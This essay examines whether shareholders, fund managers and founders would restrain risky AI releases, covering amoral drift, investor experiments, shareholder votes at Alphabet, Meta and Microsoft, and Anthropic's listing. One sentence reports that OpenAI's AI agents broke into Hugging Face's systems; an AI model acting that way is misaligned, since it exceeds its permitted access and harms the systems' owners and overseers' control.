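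Fund managers also have clients whose interests conflict. A manager might run one fund that tracks the whole market and another that holds only technology companies. Delay could help savers in the first fund and hurt those in the second, and the manager owes a duty to both. Tallarita counts this conflict among the main limits of the approach. In *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, Kahan and Rock (2023) likewise do not expect universal owners to control carbon emissions, because any serious effort would mean sacrificing some companies for others.

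The AI company's directors have a further reason to resist, because the Delaware court held in the Meta case that directors serve stockholders as investors in the company they direct. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita (2023) uses a hypothetical emissions cut at ExxonMobil to show how fiduciary duties conflict. The fund manager owes duties to the fund's investors, while the company's managers owe duties to its shareholders. If the company has a controlling shareholder, that shareholder's relationship with the minority adds another conflict. Tallarita concludes that the strategy will not achieve ambitious social goals under existing law.

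Gordon (2023) thinks the law gives directors more freedom than this. The law already lets directors accommodate a controlling shareholder's outside interests, so he asks why they may not do the same for diversified shareholders. In the *Sinclair Oil* case, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for oil exploration and gave the parent money to explore elsewhere. The court allowed the dividends because every shareholder received the same amount per share. Gordon has the stronger argument about what a board may do, but no board has to help diversified investors, so the funds still have to win votes.

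For AI companies, this is probably the largest obstacle. Tallarita looked at 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index and found that companies where insiders own more than 5% of the shares make up two-thirds of it. Control of the AI developers is tighter still. Among the big American ones, only Microsoft has neither a controlling holder nor a mission guardian, so index funds could most plausibly use their votes to slow a release there.

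### Shareholders with moral preferences

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales take a more hopeful view of shareholders. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they argue that many shareholders care about other people, and that companies should act on those preferences even when doing so reduces profit. Their argument does not depend on a fund losing money when other people suffer.

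Hart and Zingales argue against Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue profit alone and that shareholders who want to do good can give away their dividends. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, summarises their reply that avoiding a harm often costs less than undoing it. Not burning coal, for instance, reduces pollution more efficiently than cleaning the air. In the AI example, shareholders would do more good by waiting, because donating their entire average gain of 67 would cover less than half of the expected harm of 150.

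The argument should hold even if shareholders care only a little about other people. Someone with $10,000 of shares in the developer would gain $670 on average from the release. If shareholders voted on whether to delay it, his vote would matter only if it decided the result. In that case, voting for delay would lose him an expected $670 and spare other people an expected $150 billion of harm. Experiments with investors do find some willingness to pay to act on concern for others.

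In practice, this shareholder rarely gets such a vote. He may own the shares through a pension fund whose manager votes for him without asking his views. Shareholders also disagree about morality and the facts. One who thinks AI will cure diseases could vote for early release, believing it was right. Hart and Zingales's proposal would make companies follow their shareholders' values, which is safer for the public only if those values include caution about AI.

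### How amoral drift works

Hart and Zingales also explain why a company could abandon caution that most of its shareholders support, which they call amoral drift. Suppose the developer has decided to wait and is worth 1,000. A bidder who plans to release immediately expects the company to be worth 1,067, so it can offer shareholders 1,040 and still make a profit of 27 on average.

The small shareholder can now sell his $10,000 of shares for $10,400. Hart and Zingales expect him to weigh the price against the damage the bidder would do, multiplied by the chance that his decision affects the outcome. If that chance is one in a billion, refusing would prevent $150 of harm on average ($150 billion divided by a billion), but he would give up a $400 gain. Even a person who valued strangers' money as much as his own would sell. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, although most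 of them would have voted for delay.

The company's directors can anticipate this. If they want to keep control, they have to raise the share price before a bidder does, and the obvious way is to release the model themselves. The prospect of a bid could lead them to release it even if no bidder ever appears. Directors may also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, in which case they will release the model without any threat of a takeover.

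The Harvard chapter calls this last belief mistaken. For ordinary Delaware companies it is more of an exaggeration, because the business judgment rule protects most decisions to wait.

The takeover threat applies more to a mid-sized company with scattered shareholders than to the leading AI developers. Few buyers could afford a company worth $2 trillion, and none could take over Anthropic against the will of founders who hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors have less reason to think the law requires them to maximize profit.

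Hart and Zingales recommend protections of roughly this kind. A founder who wants to keep a company clean can write limits into its charter, create shares with unequal votes or give control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. But these measures work by taking power from ordinary shareholders, whose moral preferences the theory was meant to respect. If the founder's own standards slip, those shareholders may be unable to intervene.

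### When staff and suppliers own shares

The Harvard chapter starts from this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against profit-seeking shareholders, but they also gave shares to staff and to suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Like profit-seeking shareholders, these groups have a large financial interest in growth. They can also cripple the company if staff leave or suppliers cut off its computing power.

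Staff and suppliers who hold shares, like managers paid in options, have a reason to accept more risk. In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies this to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later. The board had no shareholders to answer to, but it depended on employees, who threatened to leave, and on Microsoft, which offered them jobs. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit board may not have understood how much power employees and Microsoft had, partly because it was so removed from the daily business.

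Anthropic also depends on scarce staff and large technology companies. The chapter identifies a further weakness in the trust meant to guard Anthropic's mission. The company and some of its stockholders can reportedly sue the trustees, but stockholders are unlikely to complain that a trustee allowed something unsafe but profitable. In early 2025, the chapter suggested that OpenAI might already have drifted from its mission, and it left open whether Anthropic would.

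One remedy the chapter considers is for a company to give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would have to measure safety, and the chapter warns against leaving this to a board that may itself drift from the company's mission. Typical share awards also depend on about three years of performance, which is too short if the danger takes ten years to appear.

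The other remedy is to raise money from investors who care about the mission, then pay staff and suppliers in cash. A company might sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. It might also borrow at low interest on the condition that the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. According to the chapter, private start-ups would probably not find enough buyers. Anthropic's listing weakens that objection a little, because the company can now sell securities to the public. But it may still struggle to find enough buyers, because its computing bills are enormous and most bond investors want to be repaid.

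The chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable despite these efforts, and that citizens who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin, and the chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. Employees who trusted Altman, or thought the board had explained itself badly, would have threatened to leave even if they had owned no shares.

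Amoral drift is also a somewhat strained description of what happened at OpenAI. Hart and Zingales were explaining how a company can come to ignore the decent preferences of its scattered shareholders. At OpenAI, a few powerful groups may simply have wanted growth and been able to insist on it. Such groups can also push for caution. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and committed it to safety, and researchers who are hard to replace could threaten to leave over a reckless release as easily as over a cautious board.

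## Experiments and surveys: what investors give up to avoid harm

Hart and Zingales believe that many shareholders would accept lower profits to spare other people harm. Researchers have tested this by letting people bid for shares, vote on their own pensions and say what they would pay to leave a company they object to. None of these studies was about AI, and the sums at stake for each person were small.

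Investors' reasons for giving up money to avoid harm affect what they do with their shares. Those who only want to avoid personal involvement in harm can sell their shares in a reckless AI developer to someone who doesn't mind, and a risky release still goes ahead, whereas those who want to prevent an accident have a reason to keep their shares and vote.

### Bidding for clean hands

In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) ran online auctions to separate these two motives. Each bidder started with $2, and another $1 was set aside for a charity. They bid for shares in three invented companies. One company gave part of its profit to the charity, one took money from the charity and passed it to shareholders, and one did neither. The transfers were real and ranged from 10 to 50 cents. Of 1,047 participants, 832 passed a quiz on the rules and bid.

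After each bid, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid more bought the share at that price. Participants therefore did best to bid what the share was worth to them, since a higher bid could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a bargain.

Suppose a company earns $1, gives 40 cents to the charity and pays the other 60 cents to its shareholder. In the main version of the experiment, the charity got its 40 cents whether or not the participant bought the share. Someone who cared only about money would therefore bid 60 cents, and so would someone who cared only about what the charity received. A person who liked owning a generous company would bid more, even though the extra money went to the experimenters.

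On average, each extra dollar for the charity raised participants' bids by 37 cents. An extra dollar of their own dividend raised bids by only 61 cents, which shows that they were not fully attentive. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore divide 37 by 61 and conclude that participants valued a dollar for the charity at about 61 cents of their own money. (The two 61s are a coincidence.) Participants may also have cared more about harming the charity than about helping it. Taking a dollar from the charity lowered bids by 46 cents, while giving it a dollar raised them by 28, although this difference could be due to chance.

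In the hypothetical AI release, shareholders gain $67 billion on average and other people lose $150 billion, so shareholders would prefer to wait if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about 45 cents. They would wait at 61 cents but release at the uncorrected 37 cents. Choices about 50 cents are weak evidence of what people would do with $150 billion at stake, but they do show that participants gave some weight to harm.

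In another version of the experiment, the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share. This gave participants who cared about results an extra reason to bid high for the generous company and low for the harmful one. Bonnefon and colleagues found no significant change and describe their participants as close to "100% deontological", meaning that they followed a moral rule regardless of its effect, although the data are less clear than that description suggests.

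| Participants | Change in bid per $1 for the charity, if the charity is affected anyway | Change in bid per $1 for the charity, if only a purchase affects it | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37 cents | 55 cents | 13% |
| Recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 2019 | 51 cents | 65 cents | 46% |
| Recruited on the survey platform Prolific, 2022–23 | 27 cents | 49 cents | 14% |

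Given the reported standard errors, the true gap for all participants could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 40 cents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people pay to avoid taking part in harm, but only weak evidence that this is all they pay for. The gap was also widest among the Prolific participants, whom the researchers had selected as graduates who said they used a stock-trading platform. They probably resemble real shareholders more closely than the others. Another 245 people played for stakes five times as large and behaved much the same, but the largest transfer was still only $2.50.

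Most participants could also donate some of their winnings directly to the charity, and about a quarter did. Being able to donate did not significantly change how much the charity's gains and losses affected their bids, so participants did not treat a donation as a substitute for owning a decent company. This supports Hart and Zingales against Friedman, though not quite for the reason they gave, because these bidders paid extra even when their money prevented no harm.

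### More harm, same payment

In Bonnefon and colleagues' auctions, doubling the amount that a company gave or took roughly doubled the effect on bids. Heeb, Kölbel, Paetzold and Zeisberger found much less sensitivity to scale in *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (2023). Investors in their experiment were willing to pay a substantial amount for sustainable investments, but not significantly more for those that did more good. The same was true of dedicated impact investors, who specialise in investments with social or environmental benefits. When investors compared several sustainable options, they paid more for the better ones, but the absolute amount of good still had no effect. Choosing a sustainable investment made them feel good regardless of its impact.

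The two experiments may have produced different results because they presented the harm differently. Bonnefon and colleagues gave every gain and loss in dollars, and stating impacts in money is one of the remedies Heeb and colleagues (2022) proposed when presenting their results. An investor in an AI developer gets no such figure. If Heeb and colleagues' result carries over, investors might pay about the same to avoid a company whose model could shut down payments for a day as to avoid one whose model could help kill a million people.

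Heeb and colleagues also warned that asset managers have an incentive to sell investments that make investors feel good, whether or not those investments achieve much. A fund that excluded every AI developer could attract worried savers without affecting when any model was released.

### Savers who voted on their pensions

*Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, 2021) describes a vote among members of Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a large pension fund for Dutch retail workers. Members cannot leave the fund, and poor returns can reduce their pensions or raise their contributions. In June 2018, the researchers invited 24,776 members to vote on whether the fund should press companies on a fourth United Nations Sustainable Development Goal, responsible consumption and production, in addition to the three it already pursued. The board promised to follow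 the majority's choice.

About 68% of voters wanted the fourth goal, 11% opposed it and 21% had no opinion. Some supporters may have expected it to make money, but even among members who said they expected lower returns, 58% voted in favour. That group had only about 200 people, however, and the ballot gave no estimate of how large the loss might be.

Only 6.7% of the invited members took part. They were somewhat more likely than other Dutch voters to support green parties. But they were also older and better paid than the average member, and older and richer members were less keen on sustainable investing. It is hard to tell which way the low turnout biased the result.

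The board kept its promise, and the fund held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before. In a follow-up survey in 2020, 56.5% of respondents supported the more intensive talks. But talking to companies about sustainability is a mild step, and trying to stop an AI release would require a much larger sacrifice.

In 2025, the same fund held a vote on impact investing, which made up 1% of its portfolio. The ballot made the financial risk clearer, warning that these investments might reduce pensions. *Bringing Democracy to Finance* (Smeets, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the three options, which were to stop impact investing, keep it at 1% or raise it to between 2% and 5%.

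In *Investor Democracy*, Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that 14% of the 13,619 members who took part did not know what they wanted. Among the rest, about 48% voted to expand impact investments, 39% to keep them at the current level and 16% to stop them. These figures are approximate, since they add up to 103%, but expansion clearly received the most votes, though not a majority. The board then committed to increasing its impact investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion.

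Each saver probably gave up little. The fund told voters that 1% of the portfolio equalled $3 per saver per month, according to the pensions magazine IPE. This seems to be the amount invested, not the expected loss. If so, going from 1% to 5% would put another $12 a month of each saver's money into these investments, and a saver who lost a tenth of that would be $1.20 a month worse off.

### What three days of discussion changed

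In early 2024, before the 2025 vote, 49 members of the fund spent three days listening to experts and discussing sustainable investing. At the start, two-thirds had no opinion on whether the fund should do more of it, and 24% wanted it to. By the end, 16% had no opinion and 63% wanted more. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues found that the members were about as willing to give up returns as before, but for different reasons.

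The survey asked members to choose the statement that best described their motive. One option was to avoid harmful companies on principle, whether or not this had any effect. Another was to accept a lower pension if the investment directly helped society or the environment. The share choosing the first option fell from 35% to 9%, and the share choosing the second rose from 21% to 44%. Only 43 people completed the final survey, so the first group shrank from about 15 people to 4 and the second grew from about 9 to 19.

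Bauer, Cooper and colleagues suggest that people fall back on simple rules when the consequences are too hard to work out. This could explain why investors in other experiments paid so little attention to impact. But the discussion had no comparison group. The organisers also sent 20,000 invitations and only 154 people expressed interest, so the volunteers may have been unusually willing to change their minds.

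If the explanation is right, most savers would probably start with no opinion on AI, because the link between a shareholder's vote and an AI accident is much harder to follow than the link between a loan and a housing project. Many of the others might adopt a rule such as "never own a company that builds dangerous AI", which would lead them to sell their shares when voting might do more good.

Savers also pay attention to one another. Before the 2025 vote, the researchers told some members that most participants in the three-day discussion favoured expansion, which raised support by 8.6 percentage points. Other members saw the same views presented as ordinary survey answers, with no mention of the discussion, and their support rose by 7.6 points. The members seem to have been influenced by what people like them wanted, and hardly at all by how carefully those people had thought about it.

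### Leaving a company at a personal cost

Members voted in the pension ballots without being told what their choice would cost. In *Private sanctions*, Hart, Thesmar and Zingales (2024) varied the cost in a survey about a company that refused to stop doing business in Russia. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Garcia-Appendini's published discussion of the paper, the survey randomly assigned respondents to imagine being a shareholder, an employee or a customer. They could sell their shares, quit their job or stop buying the product.

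66% said they would leave if it cost them nothing. The share fell to 53% at a cost of $100 and 43% at $500, according to an earlier version by Hart and colleagues. The first $100 put off more people than the next $400 did. Roughly two-thirds of those who would leave for free would also leave at a cost of $500, so the objection was more than symbolic for many people.

Someone with $10,000 of shares in the hypothetical AI developer would give up an average gain of $670 by delaying the release. If every shareholder had a stake of that size and felt the same about the release as respondents did about Russia, a vote for delay would probably fall short of a majority. The comparison is rough because the survey figures include people who imagined being employees or customers, and because people tend to be more generous with hypothetical money. Hart and colleagues found the same patterns among respondents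 who actually donated part of their survey payment to Ukraine. This makes the answers more believable, but giving up part of a survey payment is much easier than giving up $500.

The invasion was also an unusually clear case because the harm was already happening and constantly in the news. An AI developer's shareholders would instead be deciding about an accident that might never happen.

Hart and colleagues also varied what respondents believed about whether leaving would affect the company. Those beliefs strongly influenced respondents' answers when they imagined being shareholders, but not when they imagined being employees or customers. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded the opposite about investors. Their auctions had the advantage of using real money, but the results don't rule out a sizeable concern about impact. It is therefore too early to conclude that shareholders care only about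 avoiding personal involvement in harm.

### When one person's choice hardly counts

A small shareholder in a large company can reasonably doubt that his decision changes anything. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied the effect of such doubts in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They offered participants money to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money.

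Participants were more likely to accept money in exchange for having mice killed when they decided in groups of eight than when they decided alone. In a group, refusing the money saved the eight mice only if the other seven participants also refused. If each of those seven had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse was one in 128, so one person's refusal would save a sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. Falk and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment that used a charity instead of mice. They concluded that participants' beliefs about whether their own choice mattered were a main reason for the effect.

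Shareholders are in a similar position when they receive a takeover bid from someone planning an immediate release. If they behave as people did in the experiment, they will sell more readily than if the decision were theirs alone. Each shareholder in a company with millions of them also has more reason for doubt than a member of a group of eight.

Voting for delay, by contrast, costs a small shareholder almost nothing on average. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Timothy Feddersen and colleagues, in which people voting between a moral option and a selfish one mostly followed their principles. The evidence therefore somewhat supports Hart and Zingales's view that shareholders may vote for caution yet sell to a reckless bidder.

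### Founders' confidence

Founders have far more influence over a release than small shareholders do, so they are less able to excuse a harmful choice by doubting that it matters. Their motives are harder to test because no experimenter can offer stakes comparable to a founder's share of Anthropic. Research on entrepreneurs has examined their judgement more closely than their motives.

In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed nearly 3,000 business owners. About 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants choose whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. More people entered when skill decided who won than when luck did, especially if they had volunteered for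 the experiment knowing that skill would count. These volunteers seem to have overlooked that the others who volunteered were confident too.

AI founders also choose to enter a field where they think skill matters, so they may underrate their rivals in the same way. But both studies were about commercial success. Someone can be too optimistic about sales and still be realistic about accidents, so the studies make overconfidence about safety plausible but do not measure it.

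### From savers to fund managers

Institutions hold most shareholder votes, and fund managers differ from the people in these experiments because they vote on shares bought with other people's money. The Dutch pension board was unwilling to expand impact investing without asking its members, because the decision could affect their pensions. A manager voting on an AI release would have a similar reason to hesitate before supporting a delay, even if he personally wanted one.

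The fund manager would also know much less about the harm than the bidders did, because Bonnefon and colleagues used a quiz to make sure that bidders understood exactly how much the charity would gain or lose. In the hypothetical release, even the 3% risk of an accident could be disputed, and a manager who preferred to make money could choose to believe a lower estimate. Competition may make him even less willing to give up returns to avoid harm. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an experiment by Brodback and colleagues in which investors paid less for ethical behaviour when financial performance was poor, and a fund that has fallen behind its rivals is in a similar position.

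The small stakes could also make investors look less cautious than they would be about AI. Taking money from the charity in the auctions did not endanger participants' own families. People who give up a few cents to protect a charity might give up far more to avoid a disaster that could kill them, if they believed their decision would help.

Managers could ask their clients, as the Dutch fund did, but few institutions seem eager to be bound by the answer. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets had first looked for a large pension fund that did not yet invest sustainably and would give its members a real vote on whether to start, but they could not find one.

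## Shareholder votes and share prices: how investors respond to AI risk

Shareholders of a listed company have a right to vote, unlike the Dutch pension savers, who could vote on their fund's policy because its board let them. Since 2023, some shareholders have used their votes to raise concerns about AI. An investor who meets a modest ownership requirement can submit a shareholder proposal, which is a request that the other shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, so the board may refuse the request even if a majority votes in favour.

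Anthropic went public too late for the 2026 round of shareholder meetings, so the evidence on votes comes from older companies where AI is one of several businesses.

### What shareholders have asked for

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social issues, led a proposal at Microsoft in December 2023 for a report on AI risks such as misinformation. The fund manager Azzad and the campaign groups Ekō and Open MIC joined the proposal, which won 21% of the vote, according to Open MIC's *Ahead of This Year’s Elections, Shareholders Demand Transparency from Big Tech*. Two months later, an AI proposal at Apple won 37.5%, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. Comcast avoided a vote by agreeing to disclose more about its use of AI.

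In 2024, Arjuna and its partners took their request to Meta and Alphabet, seeking an annual report on the risks of AI misinformation to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare" and on its plans to reduce the harm, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. The database of PRI, an investor network, lists support of 16.7% at Meta (*Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta*) and 17.6% at Alphabet (*Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*).

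By 2025, conservative groups were also filing AI proposals. Alphabet's shareholders rejected three AI proposals that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The National Legal and Policy Center, Inspire Investing and a Canadian shareholder association filed them, on subjects including free speech and human rights.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The 2026 drop is weak evidence that investors became less supportive, because the three companies faced a record number of AI proposals that year and some won almost no support, while proposals repeated from 2025 won about as much as before. Support for a report on the data used to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3%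 at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. The fall from 2024 to 2025 was probably real, because a new request for a report on AI misinformation at Alphabet won only 9.3% in 2026, about half the 2024 figure.

At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, three of the six shareholder proposals at the December 2025 meeting were about AI, according to Boardroom Alpha. All six failed. GeekWire reported that two proposals on human rights each won more than 25% of the vote, far more than any of the others.

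None of the proposals on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet or Meta would have delayed an AI model or required a report on the chance of a catastrophe. The votes on them are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on the hypothetical release. A shareholder who worries about extinction might well vote against a report on water use because they think it is a waste of time.

### Removing the founders' votes

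Founders' supervoting shares can defeat any proposal at Alphabet or Meta, so the official percentages understate support among other shareholders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) gives the totals from the company's filings for that year's vote on AI misinformation, which show how large the difference was.

Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, of which 1,146 million were in favour, or 9.3%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of the 14,181 million votes in existence, which is about 7,474 million. If they voted all of them against the proposal, as the board recommended, other shareholders cast 4,897 million votes. Support among those shareholders was therefore

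1,146 / 4,897 = 23.4%.

Alphabet does not publish votes by share class, so this is an estimate. If every other holder of supervoting shares also voted no, support among the remaining shareholders was 28.6%.

Both figures are well below the 45.7% of independent shareholders who, by Open MIC's count, supported Arjuna's similar request at Alphabet in 2024. Open MIC put support among Meta's independent shareholders that year at 53.6%. It had co-filed the proposals and so had an interest in a high figure, but the official totals at Alphabet also fell sharply.

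Outside shareholders are willing to oppose the founders on other matters. In 2026 they also voted on a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote, and by the same calculation, their support was about 79%. Deference to Page and Brin therefore cannot explain why so few outside shareholders voted for the AI proposals.

### Costs to the company and harm to others

In theory, purely financial investors care about AI risks to the company but not about harm to outsiders. Most AI proposals mix the two, probably because filers need a business reason to win over institutional investors. The proposals about training data come closest to addressing an ordinary business risk, since a company that uses other people's data without permission may be sued. Those about misinformation, climate and water mainly concern harm to society.

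The table compares support in 2026. The Meta figures without Mark Zuckerberg's votes come from the blog post *Meta AGM Results*, and the Alphabet figures use the method above.

| Subject of the requested report | Main risk | Company | Official support | Support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to train AI | Lawsuits and reputation | Alphabet | 12.2% | 30.9% |
| Data used to train AI | Lawsuits and reputation | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
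| AI misinformation | Harm to society | Alphabet | 9.3% | 23.4% |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Harm to society | Alphabet | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Harm to society | Meta | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Harm to society | Amazon | 18.4% | No supervoting shares |
| Water use in AI development | Harm to society | Alphabet | 1.5% | 3.8% |

Among shareholders other than the founders, support was about 31% to 33% for the training-data requests and between 4% and 23% for the other requests. This fits the theory, but both training-data votes were on the same proposal, from one conservative group, and its wording also mentions public welfare. The 2024 misinformation proposals won more support from independent shareholders than the training-data proposals did in 2026, so a proposal's subject clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

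Even shareholders who file proposals out of concern for society seldom want a company to slow down. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, which led the climate proposal at Alphabet, for example, wanted a strategy that "preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy", according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

Boards mostly reply that they already do what the filers want. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet argued that their existing climate disclosures were enough. Alphabet's board said its AI Principles already dealt with misinformation. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI won 3.7% of the vote. The board had opposed it, pointing out that it had created a separate risk committee in October 2025.

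### How institutions decide

Norway's $2 trillion sovereign wealth fund publishes its votes, with reasons, before shareholder meetings. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, opposed a request for a report on how a company obtains data for AI because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk. It gave the same reason for opposing a report on AI tools for oil and gas production.

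The fund does sometimes vote against management. Before Microsoft's 2025 meeting, it announced that it would support a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems and oppose Satya Nadella's reappointment as chair, according to Adomaitis in *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*. But its test for AI reports focuses on a company's procedures, so a developer with thorough procedures and a dangerous model might pass.

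Vote totals do not show how individual investors voted, though they occasionally rule out a possibility. BlackRock, Alphabet's largest outside shareholder, had 2.5% of the votes, or about 355 million. The proposal for a report on water use received only 185 million votes in favor, so BlackRock cannot have voted all its shares for it. The totals for the better-supported proposals do not show whether BlackRock did so.

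Many institutions also pay proxy advisers, firms that research each ballot and recommend how to vote. The two best known are Glass Lewis and ISS. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that voting results across large and mid-sized American companies differed sharply depending on what ISS had recommended. This does not prove that ISS changed anyone's mind, because investors may have reached the same view on their own.

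Glass Lewis explains the low support by saying that investors will not override a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It cites a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon, which won 0.001% of the vote. This explanation seems fair for the weakest proposals, but it is less convincing for misinformation, because nearly half of Alphabet's independent shareholders had voted for a similar request two years earlier.

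### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Companies may leave out shareholder proposals that break certain rules, for example by interfering in ordinary business. They used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to confirm that they could. In November 2025 the SEC announced that its staff would not review these requests for the coming season, which left the decision largely to the companies.

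Glass Lewis's figures suggest that this made a difference at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. At the previous year's rate, about two would have. Alphabet gave notice of only one exclusion, and Meta of none.

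A shareholder whose proposal is excluded can still sue the company, but suing costs far more than writing to a regulator. Votes on the proposals Amazon excluded would have been unusually informative, because no founder there can outvote all other shareholders.

### What companies disclose about AI risk

Most shareholder proposals on AI ask for a report, so what companies already publish matters. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample was the 100 most valuable in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. OpenAI and Anthropic were not included because they were private at the time.

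The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to search for passages in which a company acknowledged any of 24 risks, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000, give or take about eight percentage points. The table shows how unevenly the top 100 covered some risks.

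| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI systems | 41% |
| Use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 35% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself | 4% |
| AI that acts against human goals or values (misalignment) | 2% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power in those who control AI | 0% |

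The share of companies that mention a catastrophic risk may be higher than 4%, because the weapons category, at 35%, includes biological and nuclear weapons. But that category also includes ordinary malware, which any bank would worry about, so the 35% doesn't show how many companies had mass deaths in mind.

Of the thirteen companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, eleven acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Across all the companies, Saeri and colleagues found no clear link between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. They note that this fits earlier research, which found that companies reported risks to their own finances and neglected risks to the public.

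Disclosures are an unreliable guide to how companies manage AI risk, because a company may take precautions it doesn't report or report a risk and do nothing about it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely explained which risk it was for. An investor comparing two developers' precautions would learn little from such statements.

Compulsory reporting might work better. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found listed British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the law required them to report emissions. But emissions are much easier to measure than the chance of an AI accident, so a similar rule for AI might achieve less.

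### Anthropic's share price

Investors who never vote still buy and sell shares, and a share price can move within minutes of a safety decision. In the incident that caused the most alarm in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the incident produced no direct evidence of how a share price would react. Anthropic's listing created the first share price that depends almost entirely on a leading AI developer, and within two weeks the company announced a delay.

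On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and safety. Its shares had risen 15.9% by the close that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the hypothetical release, shareholders gain by not waiting, so the theory would predict a fall in the share price. Amodei described earlier delays in launching models as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

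The share price had swung sharply before the announcement. The closing prices for the first two days come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*, the low from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the last price from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Other news at the time |
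|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading, after an offer price of $83 |
| 20 November | $88.65 at the close | Technology shares fall widely |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the day's low | Worries about AI valuations and data-centre costs |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Entry into MSCI's stock indexes approaches |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic delays training |
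| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq announces Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 |

Safety concerns do not seem to have caused Anthropic's early share-price losses. Nvidia fell about 6% and the chipmaker AMD more than 8% on Anthropic's second day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists expensive shares, computing costs and possible insider sales as the main worries.

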